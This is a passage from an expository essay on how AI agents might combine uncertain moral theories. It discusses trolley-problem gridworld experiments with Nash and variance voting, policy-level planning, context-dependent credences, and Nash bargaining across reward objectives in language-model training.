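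Ecoffet and Lehman tested both methods on *trolley problems*, standard cases in moral philosophy, which they built as gridworlds (small maps of squares). A trolley rolls towards X people. In the classic problem, the agent can stand on a switch to divert the trolley towards one bystander. In the double problem, the other track has two people on it, and the agent can also push a large man in front of the trolley. The doomsday problem is the classic one with an added action that harms a great many people. Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the utilities by hand.

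| Problem | What the agent does | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Diverts the trolley towards one person | −1 | −1 |
| Classic | Nothing | −X | 0 |
| Double | Pushes the large man | −1 | −4 |
| Double | Diverts the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Double | Nothing | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | Triggers doomsday (other options as in the classic problem) | −300 | −10 |

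Utilitarianism here counts everyone harmed, while deontology counts only harm that the agent causes and treats pushing the man as worse than diverting the trolley. During training, X varied at random between 1 and 10. The credences also varied at random, so a designer can change them later without retraining the agent.

### What the agents did

In the classic problem, Nash voting always followed the theory with the higher credence, whatever the value of X, which is hard to defend. When X is 1, diverting the trolley makes no difference under utilitarianism and is wrong under deontology, so even a small credence in deontology should be enough to rule it out. When X is 10, a modest credence in utilitarianism should be enough to justify diverting. Nash voting missed these differences because each network had only one decision to vote on, so saving any of its budget had no benefit, even when little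 was at stake.

A second decision changed this somewhat. When each episode contained two trolley problems in a row, with a new, unknown X in the second and no additional votes, the networks sometimes saved votes if the stakes in the first were low. The agent's first choice then depended partly on X. This supports Newberry and Ord's suggestion that delegates can express how much a decision matters by spending more votes on it.

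Variance voting was sensitive to the stakes even in a single decision, because it used the same scale for every value of X. If we simplify the classic problem to one choice between two acts, the standard deviation, averaged over X as in the formula, is about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. The agent should then divert the trolley when X is above about 6 if the credences are equal, or above about 3 if the credence in utilitarianism is 0.7. If the method had calculated a new scale for each X, the gap between the two acts would always have been the same size, and the more probable theory would always have won, as under Nash voting.

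In the double problem, diverting the trolley is the obvious compromise when X is large, but Nash voting never chose it, apart from minor artefacts of training. The network with more credence could outvote the other for its favourite action, so it would have gained nothing by compromising. Nash bargaining would divert the trolley if, for example, X is 6, the credences are equal and the disagreement point is (−6, −4), the lowest value on each theory. Diverting then gains 4 on utilitarianism and 3 on deontology, while each of the other options gains nothing on one of the two theories.

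Ecoffet and Lehman then hid each network's opponent during training. Each network played as a randomly chosen theory, which could be utilitarianism, deontology or an "altered deontology" under which pushing the man is better than diverting the trolley. The networks could no longer tailor their votes to a known rival, and the agent occasionally chose the compromise when utilitarianism faced deontology in testing. Under variance voting, the agent chose it whenever the credences were fairly close, and more often as X rose. The experiment confirms that tactical voting can undo a compromise even when nobody has programmed the tactics.

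Variance voting did badly in the doomsday problem for the same reason that option D distorted the happiness AI's choice. The agent never triggered doomsday, but having the option made it more likely to do nothing. In the same simplified version, with X at 5, the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 57% without the doomsday option, but above about 89% with it. Nash voting was unaffected, since neither theory supported doomsday and neither network could gain by spending votes on it. Ecoffet and Lehman note that leaving out dominated options would not help if the agent had even a small credence in a theory that favoured doomsday.

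A fourth gridworld involved a sequence of choices. To push the large man, the agent first had to lie to a guard, which is slightly wrong on deontology and neutral on utilitarianism. Lying and then not pushing is therefore dominated by doing neither, yet agents trained with ordinary Q-learning often did it. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow. The utilitarian vote for lying was therefore too high, because it was based on a push that deontology would then outvote. The methods that Ecoffet and Lehman recommend estimate what the agent will actually do next, and they almost never produced the pointless lie. An agent that adds its readings should likewise predict its own later compromises when it judges an early step.

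### How far the gridworlds reach

Ecoffet and Lehman trained each version only once, and the boundary between choices did not always settle. For unstable cases, they published the result they judged most representative of the equilibrium. Nash voting on two double problems in a row was so unstable that they could not tell whether an equilibrium exists. Variance voting was steadier, but they constructed a case in which it can never settle because each action changes the variances so that the other action wins.

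These experiments show how a rule behaves once somebody has supplied the utilities and credences. They are useful demonstrations, and the reasons for most of the results are simple enough to apply to readings too. But none of the experiments involves replacing a world model or translating a goal. The two theories also lack the agreement on old cases that could give readings a fixed unit and so prevent the doomsday effect.

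### Comparing whole plans

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) avoids separate votes by comparing whole policies. Its planner first discards dominated policies, which are worse than another policy on some consideration and better on none. It then assesses each possible outcome in hindsight. There is an objection to an outcome under a theory if a different policy could have led to something better on that theory and also had better prospects at the start. The planner chooses the policy with the lowest *non-acceptability*, which is the sum of the objections to each outcome, weighted by that outcome's probability.

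In their test case, Hal has lost his insulin and won't receive more for 200 minutes. Every ten minutes without it, he has a 60% chance of dying. He could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who would then have a 10% chance of dying every ten minutes. When Hal's welfare and Carla's rank equally, the planner has Hal steal the insulin, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. Adding an equally ranked ban on theft raises the non-acceptability to 0.237 but doesn't change the decision. In another version, the ban allows theft with compensation, and Carla's welfare ranks below both Hal's welfare and the ban. The non-acceptability is then 0.147, and Hal leaves as much money as he can. When Carla's welfare ranks first, Hal waits at home.

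The planner solved this problem in less than a tenth of a second, but Kolker and colleagues expect the computation required to grow exponentially and recommend the method only for small problems. The method ranks theories instead of giving them credences. It counts objections theory by theory, so a theory that appears twice counts twice, which is a serious drawback for an agent with many similar readings.

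### Credences that depend on the action

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that an agent's credence in a theory should vary with the situation and even with the action being judged. They imagine a firefighting robot, FROBO, in a burning hospital during a blockade. It can save either a store of insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. FROBO lacks the computing power to predict the blockade's effects reliably, so they reduce its credence in any judgement that depends on such predictions.

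One of Szabo and Modgil's examples has two theories. Act utilitarianism has a credence of 0.6 and gives the left room 1 and the right room 0. The second theory, which follows rules where it has them and calculates otherwise, has a credence of 0.4 and gives the rooms 4 and 3. But its score for the right room comes from a simple rule about saving lives, which needs no predictions, so its credence for that room rises to about 0.87 and act utilitarianism's falls to about 0.13. The totals are 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 for the left room and 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61 for the right, so FROBO chooses the right room even though both theories score the left room higher. They prove that this can happen with a broad class of rules for combining theories, including adding.

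They regard this as a form of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern found within separate groups reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had a lower admission rate than men overall but a higher one in most of the largest departments, mainly because women tended to apply to departments that admitted few people. The comparison does not help their case much, because the overall figure at Berkeley was misleading, and the departments correspond to the theories that both favour the left room.

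The result also depends on where each theory's scale has its zero, which is arbitrary. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's scores leaves its preferences unchanged, but the totals become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, so FROBO goes left. Normally the zero doesn't affect which option has the highest total, because each theory has the same weight for every option. It seems better to account for unreliable predictions in the utilities, by lowering the expected value of saving the insulin if the blockade may soon end. If that made the right room better on both theories, there would be no paradox.

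### Bargaining inside language models

Developers who train a language model on several rewards at once face a similar problem of combination. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) includes a training method based on Nash bargaining. For each objective m, the program calculates a gradient gₘ, the direction in which to change the model's parameters to increase that reward fastest. It then looks for positive weights αₘ such that the combined update, d = Σ αₘ·gₘ, satisfies

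αₘ·(gₘ · d) ≈ 1

for every objective. The quantity gₘ · d is roughly how much the update improves objective m. Weights that satisfy the condition exactly give the direction with the largest product of improvements, so this is Nash's rule with the unchanged model as the disagreement point. Multiplying one reward by 10 has no effect, because its weight falls by the same factor.

The method also has the difficulties of bargaining where the fallback is to do nothing. If no small update improves every objective, the condition has no solution, but the program may still change the model because it keeps the weights within fixed limits. Each training step is also a separate bargain, so an exact solution would never accept a small loss on one objective now in return for a large gain on it later.

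Other work gives language models conflicting instructions. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) studies how models resolve conflicts between instructions of equal authority, using paired personas such as a staunch conservative and a committed progressive. In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), agents with opposed instructions deliberate, for example when one is told to design something permanent and the other something disposable. Such studies can show whether models compromise or pick a side, but the instructions conflict from the start.

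None of these experiments tests translations of a single goal. Such a test would train an agent in a world where, for example, clicks and smiles always occur together, then give it a better world model and situations where one occurs without the other. The agent would have to produce the readings and credences itself before combining them. The experimenters could decide in advance which reading they meant, or leave that undecided, and compare how adding, bargaining and voting perform in each case.
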